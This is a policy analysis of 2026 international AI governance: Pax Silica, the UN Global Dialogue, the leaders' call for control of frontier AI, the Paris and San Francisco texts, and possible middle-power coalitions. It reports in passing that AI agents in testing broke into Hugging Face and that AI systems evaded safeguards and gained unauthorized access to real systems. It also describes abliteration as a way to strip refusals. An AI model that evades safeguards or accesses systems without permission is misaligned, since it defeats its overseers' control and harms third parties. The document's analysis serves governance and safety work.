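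Thirty-five governments also signed a separate joint statement on AI. They included members such as India, South Korea and the UAE, as well as Bahrain, which had not yet joined the group (Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026)). In the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the statement mentions no harm from AI, severe or otherwise, and nobody responsible for preventing one. The signatories call for "pro-growth" regulation, investment and joint research, and offer wider access to computing power. They do not promise that a partner will keep access to the models it already uses.

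Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said at the summit that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He spoke briefly about danger, defending the careful release of the strongest models as a way to protect America's friends from attack (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). The two remarks are compatible in principle, since a government can favour wide access while holding back one dangerous model, but they are harder to reconcile with an order that treated every partner's citizens as part of the danger.

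S. Krishnan of India's IT ministry raised the risk of losing access to AI models with American officials on 25 June. India was thinking of using models such as Anthropic's in public services, which would have to keep running if access ended. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs", he said, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

Krishnan gave two slightly different versions of the American answer. He told ANI that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", and told the South China Morning Post that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", adding, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

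The first version depends on Washington continuing to trust India. The second covers only what India has already received, so the United States could withhold the next model without breaking its word. Krishnan spoke of an understanding rather than a signed agreement, and a week later Axios reported that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access at its discretion. The assurance has some value because American companies would lose business in an enormous market if the United States broke it, but India cannot enforce it.

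The UAE asked for a say in the controls as well as continuity. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" of controlling such technologies, so that they would apply similar standards instead of having something imposed on them. He did not object to controls as such. The UAE had also offered oversight in return, through a system that G42 proposed in February to satisfy Washington. It would show continuously where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised.

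### The first UN dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after Fable's return. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who stressed adoption and economic growth.

The Dialogue received the first report of the UN's scientific panel, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. If that pace holds, the tasks will be about 2.7 to 5.7 times as large by the Dialogue's second session, ten months after the first. The General Assembly has so far not authorised any further sessions.

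The panel also noted that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. This goes further than anything governments had agreed in Paris or New Delhi, because it means that a lack of proof is not a sufficient reason to wait. The panel's report shares several concerns with Bengio's separate International AI Safety Report, including biological risks and cyberattacks, and both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risk before release. The panel's report also links chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental health harms.

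The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It traced the AI divide to unequal influence over how the technology develops, as well as unequal access to it. This second finding supports Sharaf's request better than Krishnan's, since a guaranteed subscription gives a country no influence over the next model. But the panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

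India's statement addressed only some of the panel's concerns. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said that AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He named no specific misuse and did not discuss systems that escape control. He also said developing countries must close "glaring capacity gaps" before they can take a meaningful part in governance. That order puts safety after capacity-building, which is awkward if AI capabilities grow as fast as the panel reported.

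Singh also insisted that the discussion belonged at the United Nations, which the New Delhi declaration had left out. He called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", though it can only hold discussions. Within two weeks, India had sought an American assurance in Washington and praised universal governance in Geneva. Both moves make sense for a country that depends on American models and wants a say in the rules.

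Most governments seem to have shared India's order of priorities. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations before the session, including one round held beside the New Delhi summit (ANI's *India Leads at UN's First Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)). Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Ranking safety lower does not prove that governments thought it unimportant. The EU, at least, asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

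Rwanda took a more practical route when President Paul Kagame helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together leaders from countries including Nigeria, Singapore and Kazakhstan and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. A small state could use its membership to ask developers directly about safeguards, though developers would not be obliged to answer.

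### What Washington and Beijing offered

China presented its own plan in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese officials described it as a partner that would help countries build their own AI, in contrast to an exclusive club. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among specialists that July, which gives a useful comparison with Pax Silica:

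| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main grouping | Pax Silica, 24 signatories in June | World AI Cooperation Organization, 29 signatories in July |
| Offer to partners | A place in AI supply chains, investment, American systems | Help with domestic capability, openly released models |
| What specialists doubted | No public roadmap, and little money for its ambitions | Few clear commitments, no Western and few African signatories |
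| Treatment of danger | National security reviews at home, export controls abroad | "Security governance" as one of eight areas in an action plan |

The American offer includes the best models, but partners have now seen how quickly Washington can withdraw them. Many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about continued access. Pax Silica's new fund expected to make three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, which is small compared with the cost of a single data centre.

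The specialists thought China had helped more through the models its companies release than through its diplomacy. Several firms were already turning to Chinese models or mixing them with American ones. That protects a country from a sudden cut-off, since nobody can switch off a model it has already downloaded. But Chinese companies were starting to release their best work in stages, for commercial reasons, which made the supply less certain.

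Neither the United States nor China offered middle powers a say in deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Specialists disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers took catastrophic risk seriously yet. In May the two governments had said they would resume their talks on AI safety, paused since 2024. Those talks could reduce the danger for everyone, but other countries might learn the results only afterwards.

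### When access and protection pull apart

In cyber defence, the demand for access to AI models largely overlaps with the demand for protection from attack, because a power company looking for its own weaknesses needs the same tool an attacker would use to find them. Giving vetted defenders access to a model such as Mythos can meet both demands, though each new user adds some risk of theft or misuse.

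India's request is different, because protection sometimes requires an abrupt cut-off. If testers found a way to unlock every dangerous cyber skill of a widely used model, the safe response would be to switch it off immediately, which is what Krishnan had asked the United States not to do. Protection and continued access can be partly reconciled if users fall back on an older model and the same rule applies to Americans and foreigners. Fable already works a little like this, since an older model answers the requests that Fable's filters block.

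Agreeing in advance on what counts as an emergency would also help. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. With such a scale, India could tell a real danger from a pretext. Anthropic invited other companies to help write it, but governments outside the United States have the most to gain from taking part.

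Openly released models sharpen the conflict because nobody can recall them. This secures a country's access but also keeps the models available to people who misuse them.

Customer access also does nothing to reduce the danger of accidents during testing. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing before release broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. A foreign government would get no warning of such an accident from export controls or a guaranteed subscription. For such a warning, outsiders would need to see what developers are testing and which safeguards are in place. Sharaf's request for a part in the process could lead to that visibility, but the assurance India sought could not.

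## September to November 2026: leaders call for control of frontier AI

In mid-September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was calling other leaders about AI. The week before, Evan Hubinger, a research team leader at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of development. Støre compared the situation to the arms trade, telling the news agency NTB that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, "we would have stepped in" (translated from Norwegian; Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

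A government can intervene in an arms company because it licenses the factory and can close it. Norway has no frontier AI developer to license, so Støre had to start with other governments, most of which also have none. On 21 September, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models with leaders from 18 other countries and the European Commission. They released it as governments gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, rather than through a summit, and left it open for others to sign.

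### A warning about events

The September leaders wrote about things that had already happened, whereas governments at Bletchley Park had written about harm that frontier models could cause. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders say that AI systems have recently got around safeguards during tests, exploited security flaws and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They name no incident, but several had occurred that summer, including the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

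This weakens an argument that had helped keep the subject out of earlier texts. Before the 2025 Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy could say that there was no evidence of AI escaping human control. By September 2026 a sceptic had to argue about what the incidents meant. A sceptic can still argue that an agent that gets into a company's servers causes a security breach, and that companies usually recover from those. The case for catastrophe also depends on the claim that a much more capable system might behave in the same way and that nobody could then stop it.

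The leaders did not spell out that step. They wrote of "serious risks to safety and security" but did not use the words "catastrophic" or "misalignment" or mention biological weapons. This wording probably made signatures easier to collect, since a prime minister who thinks talk of extinction is overblown can still object to software that breaks into other people's computers. It also lets a government treat the whole matter as cybersecurity. Even so, the wording describes something closer to loss of control than to misuse, because the leaders wrote about what AI systems had done, not what people had done with them. They added that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

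They also cited "leading scientists and executives" who warn that development could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. The executives are less reliable sources, since they set the pace of development and may gain from making their products sound powerful. The incidents are better evidence because they depend less on anyone's motives.

### Tests, incident reports and perhaps an institution

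The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". A company can make testing mandatory for its own staff, but it can also waive that rule when a competitor is about to launch. Only a law would require the company itself to test, and the signatories did not promise to pass one.

They were more precise about the evaluators, who should have "sufficient access to assess risks". An outsider who can only type questions into the finished product can test the model only with all its safeguards on. The evaluator needs a version without the safeguards, and probably several weeks with it, to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Checking whether a model misbehaves when it works alone for days requires records of how the developer's own staff have used it. Companies have given this kind of access to a few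 bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, but the leaders did not specify who decides what access is sufficient.

The demand for testing before deployment has a gap. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents, so a check just before release would have come too late. Developers also use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to customers, and the risk of losing control of a system is at least as high in that period as at launch.

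The leaders wanted common standards and "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" from governments and regional organisations. If an AI agent being tested in California got into a hospital network in Kenya today, Kenyan officials might hear about it from the hospital or a newspaper. Under shared reporting, the developer would tell an authority at home, which would warn its counterparts abroad, and officials in Nairobi could look for the same intrusion elsewhere. For a country without developers of its own, this is probably the most useful of the demands and the easiest to meet. It needs an agreed definition of "serious", which the leaders did not give. Without one, companies would report anything from every odd result to nothing, depending on how cautious they are.

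The leaders made their most ambitious demand of the members of the United Nations, asking them to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Verification means checking that developers or governments do what they have said they will do. The leaders did not specify a method. It could involve auditing test records, counting chips in data centres, or sending inspectors, and these differ enormously in how much a state would have to give up.

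When ministers discussed capability thresholds in Seoul in 2024, they meant the point at which a model would need extra safeguards. In the September call, crossing a threshold leads to a meeting, and nothing in the text would stop training in the meantime. For the meeting to happen, states would have to agree on the threshold, somebody would have to test for it, and the developer would have to report the result to a body that may have no power to demand it. The states would then have to meet before the developer or a competitor had moved on to a stronger model.

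Meetings would still have some value. In June, foreign governments learned of an American decision about Anthropic's models only after it took effect, and an institution of this kind would give them a right to attend discussions when a dangerous ability appeared. But governments that agree to "explore" are not committed to anything further, and one could sign believing that the exploring would take many years.

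### The clause on access

The leaders wanted oversight to become stronger "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The concern with access that had been prominent in New Delhi appears mostly in this clause. It may only restrain the signatories from using safety as a pretext for keeping others out. Or it may oblige them to make up for benefits that poorer countries lose because of safety measures, for instance when a developer withholds a model that a Kenyan bank could have used to find its own weaknesses.

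As part of their demand on governments, they said countries in all regions should have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", but they promised no computing power, money or models. This would help countries judge models for themselves. A regulator in Nairobi that could commission a trustworthy test, or read the results of one done in Singapore, would depend less on a developer's assurances. Sharing the ability to test models is also much less dangerous than sharing the models, although some test methods for biological weapons are too sensitive to publish.

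The clause refers to the *benefits* of AI, which slightly eases the conflict between sharing and safety: people everywhere gain from the software patches that a restricted model makes possible, for example. But a country that wants an AI industry will not regard patches as a fair share. The leaders do not say whether sharing or safety takes priority when a model is both very useful and too dangerous to release widely.

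### Who was on the first list

Reports disagree about how many countries signed, partly because the list has more names than countries. It has 22 names. Two of them are Finnish, since Prime Minister Petteri Orpo signed alongside Stubb, and one is Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
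- **Middle East and Central Asia:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the UAE
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Canada and Singapore

The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or the 21 may already include the Commission. Later reports of 22 countries may reflect another signature, or may just repeat the number of leaders.

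India, Brazil, South Korea and Saudi Arabia were not on the first list. On 22 September, Stanciuc still counted India among the absent AI powers, along with the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan. An absence at that point shows little more than that a government had not signed within a day or so of publication. Six governments' later signatures show that their earlier absences did not reflect hostility to AI governance. Britain, France and Japan signed a more detailed text in Paris seven weeks later, which cites the September call with approval. Bahrain, South Africa and Türkiye had not signed the much milder New Delhi declaration but were on the September list from the start.

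The list also seems to largely reflect the contacts of two Nordic leaders. Six of the twenty countries are Nordic or Baltic, and none is Latin American or South Asian. The absence of Brazil and India is therefore part of a wider regional gap, which could mean that nobody there agreed or that few people there were asked. Britain may instead have stayed off the list because it had its own plan. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20.

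Brazil's absence is the hardest to explain from the statement's content. The leaders wanted a new institution at the United Nations, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had called for UN governance of AI at New Delhi in February. They also wanted to narrow regional gaps in expertise. Brazil might have wanted firmer promises on access, or an election campaign at home may have left little time to consider the statement. There is little evidence for either explanation.

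### What governments told the General Assembly

In New York on 22 September, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that the changes AI brings must not create new divides, and urged developing countries to raise their concerns through the platforms they already have, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026). Four days later, in the General Debate, he defended every country's freedom to build AI models in line with its own priorities. He called AI potentially "a transformational driver" of prosperity, but warned that its misuse was sharpening bias and eroding mutual respect.

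In the remarks that IANS reported, Jaishankar took no position on the leaders' call. His remarks do not directly conflict with it, because a state can build its own models and still have them tested, and the call would not ban training. India's models are also well short of the frontier, so a duty that starts at a high capability threshold would not apply to them for some time.

The conflict could come later, if states ever used such a threshold to decide who may build the strongest systems. India has refused for decades to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five states as nuclear powers and bars the rest, because it regards that division as unfair. India could see a limit on frontier AI in much the same way if American and Chinese companies had already passed it. Jaishankar did not make this comparison, and India has not given its own explanation. But the comparison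 suggests that, before joining an institution, India would want to know whether the limits would bind those already ahead.

Lula raised AI again when he opened the General Debate on 22 September, but his main theme was the failure of the United Nations. In the English text of *President Lula's full speech at the 81st UN General Assembly* (Lula da Silva and Fox, 2026), he says of the UN that "Its credibility has never been so low." He blamed the Security Council for not doing its job and leaving everyone a victim of its "immobility". This is an awkward position for the leader who has argued hardest that only the UN can govern AI. He would presumably answer that the UN fails because powerful states block it, and that smaller groups of countries give those states even more control. That may be true, but it does not make the UN any better able to act on a dangerous model.

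At the Assembly, President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea spoke of a coalition of "constructive contributor" states. The label fits South Korea, which makes essential chips, has a law on frontier safety and belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, but it doesn't indicate whether his government would sign the call.

Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, made the argument from dependence most fully. He said a small number of private actors now had great influence over how billions of people communicate, work, pay for things and get their information. He wanted developing countries to be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets". He also raised the issue of data centres using water, energy and land in countries where few of the profits stay. The summit texts had mostly treated this resource use as a matter of efficiency. He accepted that the benefits of AI were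 enormous, but said the risks were too.

The German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, started from nearly the same complaint. Companies in only two countries hold most of the world's AI patents, he said, and "whenever power becomes global, responsibility must become global, too". He concluded that states should agree on common safety requirements for the most capable models, whereas the Malaysian minister had concluded that others should share in the technology. Concern about concentrated power can therefore lead governments to demand access, control or both. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, came close to demanding both. He warned that badly governed AI could deepen inequality, put people out of work and expose critical systems, and added that national laws cannot regulate a technology that crosses every border.

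Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, also combined the two demands. He called AI "the most urgent frontier" and asked for spending on science, infrastructure and skills, together with safeguards to keep people in control. Singapore and Germany had both signed the leaders' call a few days earlier. Cameroon linked access to technology to a much older demand for reform of the international financial system, which suggests how quickly a debate among 193 members moves away from frontier models.

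President Donald Trump rejected international control of AI, as his official Michael Kratsios had in New Delhi. This refusal matters more to the leaders' call than all the other absences combined. Companies can adopt safety protocols and other governments can share incident reports without the United States, but an institution meant to check what frontier developers do could verify almost nothing if the country with most of those developers stayed out.

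### Companies brief the Security Council

On 23 September leaders of AI companies briefed the UN Security Council, which Lula had accused of immobility the day before. The choice of forum was significant because the Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can pass resolutions that bind every member state. It has used such resolutions to impose lists of banned weapons exports. In principle, it could also quickly create a worldwide duty to report stolen models if governments wanted one.

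In practice, any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to nearly all frontier developers. The Council could not bind either country without its agreement. Middle powers are in an even weaker position there than at the summits. India, Brazil, Germany and Japan have campaigned for permanent seats for years without success, and countries outside the Council have no vote on its decisions. A briefing by company leaders also leaves governments dependent on the companies' account of their own products. It can still be useful if it makes executives repeat in public, before diplomats, warnings they had posted online. The governments that met in Paris in November listed the session as part of the groundwork for their own text.

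### The Paris call names misalignment

The statement from Macron's 2025 summit named only one AI risk, the risk to information. On 9 November 2026 he again brought governments and companies together in Paris, and the signatories wrote about "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control" and about misuse of models in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The leaders' call in September had described incidents without naming a cause. The Paris text names it in technical terms, closer to the language ministers had used in Seoul.

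The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Neither list includes India, Brazil, South Korea, Saudi Arabia or the UAE, though the UAE had signed the September call. This text also remained open for others to sign.

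Unlike any of the governments' summit declarations, this text also carries the signatures of companies. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere and Hugging Face, the victim of the summer's break-in, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The Canadian copy also lists the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society signatories, among them Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, all of which are missing from the Dutch copy. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) asks for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", but the Canadian copy omits verification. This is probably an editor's slip, although verification is the item that a reluctant developer would most want removed.

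The companies' strongest promise in Paris was about shutdown. They committed to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including for models still in training or used only by their own staff. Including these models closes much of the gap in the September demand for tests before deployment, because it covers the period in which the summer's accidents happened. But the promise is limited to operations within the companies' control, and a company cannot shut down a stolen copy or an open-weight model that someone else is running. The companies also did not say when they would use the mechanism, whereas in Seoul developers had promised not to deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a threshold.

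Two qualifications greatly weaken the text's commitment to outside testing. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets one institute look at its models for a week could comply without doing anything more.

The signatories also committed themselves to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. This might end voluntary safety in countries with good standards, but it requires nothing where no authority has set any. The clause therefore has the most force in the EU, which has binding duties on the largest models. Its effect on American developers at home depends on the US government, which did not sign. Sierra Leone or Bahrain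 could cite the clause if either decides to write its own standards.

Governments accepted that laws should make clear who is responsible for "large-scale damages", including when the harm crosses a border. This is potentially one of the most valuable lines in the text for countries that import AI. If a model trained in San Francisco helped to shut down a power grid in West Africa, the victims would currently have to work out which court would hear their case. However, the governments only recognised the need for clarity, and one reason they gave was legal certainty for companies.

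The text deals with open models more frankly than any of the summit declarations did. Developers acknowledged the risk from "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's internal weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They want to address that risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but the text doesn't explain how to do both, and nobody yet has a reliable way to release model weights that users cannot alter. Mistral and Hugging Face signed the text even though their businesses rely on open models.

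The September leaders had asked governments to share incident reporting, and it made some progress in Paris. The signatories wanted to agree on how to classify incidents, and they extended the idea from accidents to "precursor signals" of serious harm, such as a test result that alarms the developer before anything has gone wrong. But they would explore only "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", rather than how to build one. Governments made a firmer promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. A channel in Paris or Ottawa can protect staff at Mistral or Cohere, but it can do less for an engineer in San Francisco, whose job depends on American law.

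The signatories offered information to countries without frontier AI. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and benchmarks. They also wanted the renamed network of AI safety institutes to make its methods more accessible to countries in different regions. These measures make the September clause on trusted evaluation somewhat more concrete. The New Delhi summit had recognised a similar collection, the Trusted AI Commons, and the Paris text does not specify how the new repository would relate to it.

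The Paris text names the September call as part of its groundwork but leaves out two of its elements, capability thresholds and a new international institution. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Paris call lacks teeth. That is plainly right about enforcement, since no one can fine or exclude a signatory that breaks its word. It would be too harsh a judgment of the content, because developers of some of the world's strongest models joined governments in stating that misalignment could lead to loss of control and that developers need to be able to switch their systems off during training.

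### The San Francisco Declaration

Six days later, on 15 November, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which reflected a very different idea of security. The American official Jacob Helberg had invited members of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, to a retreat in San Francisco. The signatories were the group's seven founders (the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) and India, Qatar and the UAE.

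Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's contents based on a US State Department release, which uses "Super Intelligence" where most governments write "AI". The table compares the declaration with the two earlier texts.

| | Leaders' call, 21 September | Paris call, 9 November | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November |
|---|---|---|---|
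| Harm named | AI systems that evade safeguards and break into real systems | Misuse in cyber and mass-casualty weapons; misalignment and loss of control | Theft of technology, hostile control of infrastructure, economic coercion |
| Held responsible | Companies for testing, governments for standards | Each actor according to its role, with most detail on frontier developers | Hostile actors for the harm, partner governments for protection |
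| Action requested | Mandatory testing, incident reporting, a possible international institution | Common evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, alerts, channels for whistleblowers | Stronger enforcement of national protections, with five working groups |
| Offered to countries without frontier AI | Expertise and trusted evaluation | Published test results and shared tools | Mutually beneficial access to technology, for partners |

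The San Francisco signatories want to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure. The technology covers software, materials, know-how and manufacturing equipment whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military advantage or economic leverage. The infrastructure includes ports, power networks and communications. According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), Helberg told the Financial Times that a chip's design, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries, so the partners have to treat their security as a shared responsibility.

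The State Department's account attributes all of these harms to people who might steal the components and none to an AI system itself, which is odd for a declaration about the foundations of superintelligence. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes the aim as combating unauthorised transfer or misuse. The text could still reduce one catastrophic risk. If "software" and "knowledge" include the weights of a frontier model, then better protection makes it harder for a terrorist group or a hostile army to get a copy with the safeguards stripped out. Security against theft does not protect against a model that its own developer cannot control, but one of the proposed working groups will deal with "SI security and resilience", and a government that cared about loss of control could try to raise it there.

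This declaration, too, imposes few obligations for now. It establishes principles and working groups, but 凤凰网 notes that it contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. Some EU members nonetheless worried that the American rules were too broad and might restrict their freedom to regulate. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. Europe has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce advanced chips.

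China's foreign ministry replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed circles or divide along ideological lines. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the supply chain in the name of security. The complaint about exclusion resembles Brazil's and has some force against a group that chooses its own members. But a pact to guard technology from rivals could hardly admit everyone, and China was also preparing its own controls on AI exports that autumn.

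Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed both the September call and the San Francisco text, so at least some governments consider the two compatible. India signed only the San Francisco text, and Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) presents the decision as a step to protect critical technologies. Signing is consistent with Jaishankar's speech, because a country that wants its own models needs other countries' chips. The signatories say that diversified supply chains should let each of them keep access to critical technology, which is close to what Indian officials had asked Washington for in June. Read literally, the warning against excessive dependence would apply to American models as much as to Chinese minerals. As reported, though, the declaration gives India no way to object if the United States cuts off its supply.

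## Which coalitions are possible, and what they could do

By late November 2026, a middle power could have endorsed seven texts on AI, four from the main summits and three from that autumn. The table shows which of these texts twelve middle powers endorsed. For the autumn texts it uses the first lists of signatories, so a "No" there may only mean that the country had not signed yet.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Leaders' call, September 2026 | Paris call, November 2026 | San Francisco, November 2026 |
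|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
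| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Türkiye | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **12** | **11** | **10** | **10** | **5** | **2** | **4** |

Eight of the twelve endorsed all four summit texts, but they split over the three autumn texts. No country in the world signed all three. The UAE signed the leaders' call and the San Francisco Declaration, while Japan and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration and the Paris call. Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia signed none of them, although all four had endorsed the warning of catastrophe at Bletchley Park.

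Six of the twelve signed at least one of the two autumn calls on AI safety: Canada, Germany, Japan, Kenya, Türkiye and the UAE. The split does not simply follow wealth or region. The table cannot show how worried a government is or what it would give up. The San Francisco signatories were all members of Pax Silica, so the "No" for Brazil or Kenya in that column is not evidence of their preferences. Canada, Japan and the UAE each endorsed six texts, but in three different combinations.

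### Four possible coalitions

A coalition also needs a shared interest and something to bargain with.

| Coalition | Likely members | Shared interest | Leverage | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing and incident reporting | The network of AI safety institutes, plus countries now outside it | Early warning about models built elsewhere | Testing expertise, conditions of sale | Developers decide what testers see |
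| An institution at the United Nations | Signatories of the leaders' call, perhaps with Brazil and India | A seat when states discuss a dangerous capability | Numbers and legitimacy | American refusal |
| Pooled computing power or joint bargaining for access | Japan, South Korea and EU members, with others later | Protection against a sudden cut-off | Public purchasing | Cost, and reliance on American chips |
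| Pressure through markets or supply chains | The EU, including the Netherlands, with Japan and South Korea | A say in how developers behave | Chipmaking equipment, memory chips, a large market | Retaliation |

### Testing models and reporting incidents

Britain's AI Security Institute already does some of this work. After it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the technology minister, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models, but other countries depend on what Britain is free to share. Kendall also insisted that working with them should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, so there may be a limit to how hard Britain would press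 an American company on their behalf.

Governments could rely less on goodwill if they wrote testing and reporting into law. Schwab and colleagues examined how far twenty middle-power jurisdictions had done so by 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had something on at least three of these, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Eleven covered all four subjects, and just five of those had more than one provision on each. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction placed a binding duty on a developer to evaluate its model. (South Korea's law requires developers to assess risks, which the researchers count separately.)

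The prohibitions target uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities, so in most cases officials can't act until someone misuses a system. Reporting rules mostly come from older regulatory regimes and apply to users of AI, such as banks or online platforms. They would probably miss an accident during a developer's own tests, where the worst incidents of summer 2026 began. The researchers also found no duty to report near misses, and no way to add up small related incidents that together point to a serious fault.

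Their figures leave out national-security law and companies' voluntary pledges, and a percentage of provisions does not show how much each one matters. Still, their main recommendation seems right: governments can close gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to ban. Several countries could adopt one definition of a serious incident that includes near misses during testing, and make reporting a condition of selling a model to their public bodies. A developer might ignore such a rule in one small market but would find it harder to ignore in fifteen. The countries need not be rich, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample.

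### What a UN institution would have to do

The leaders who signed the September call wanted states to explore an institution that could verify commitments on frontier AI. A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, shows how intrusive verification could become. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can do so safely, which might take decades. The researchers regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable.

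The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips through supply records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to any chips found. The agreement would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms allow small training runs to produce more capable models.

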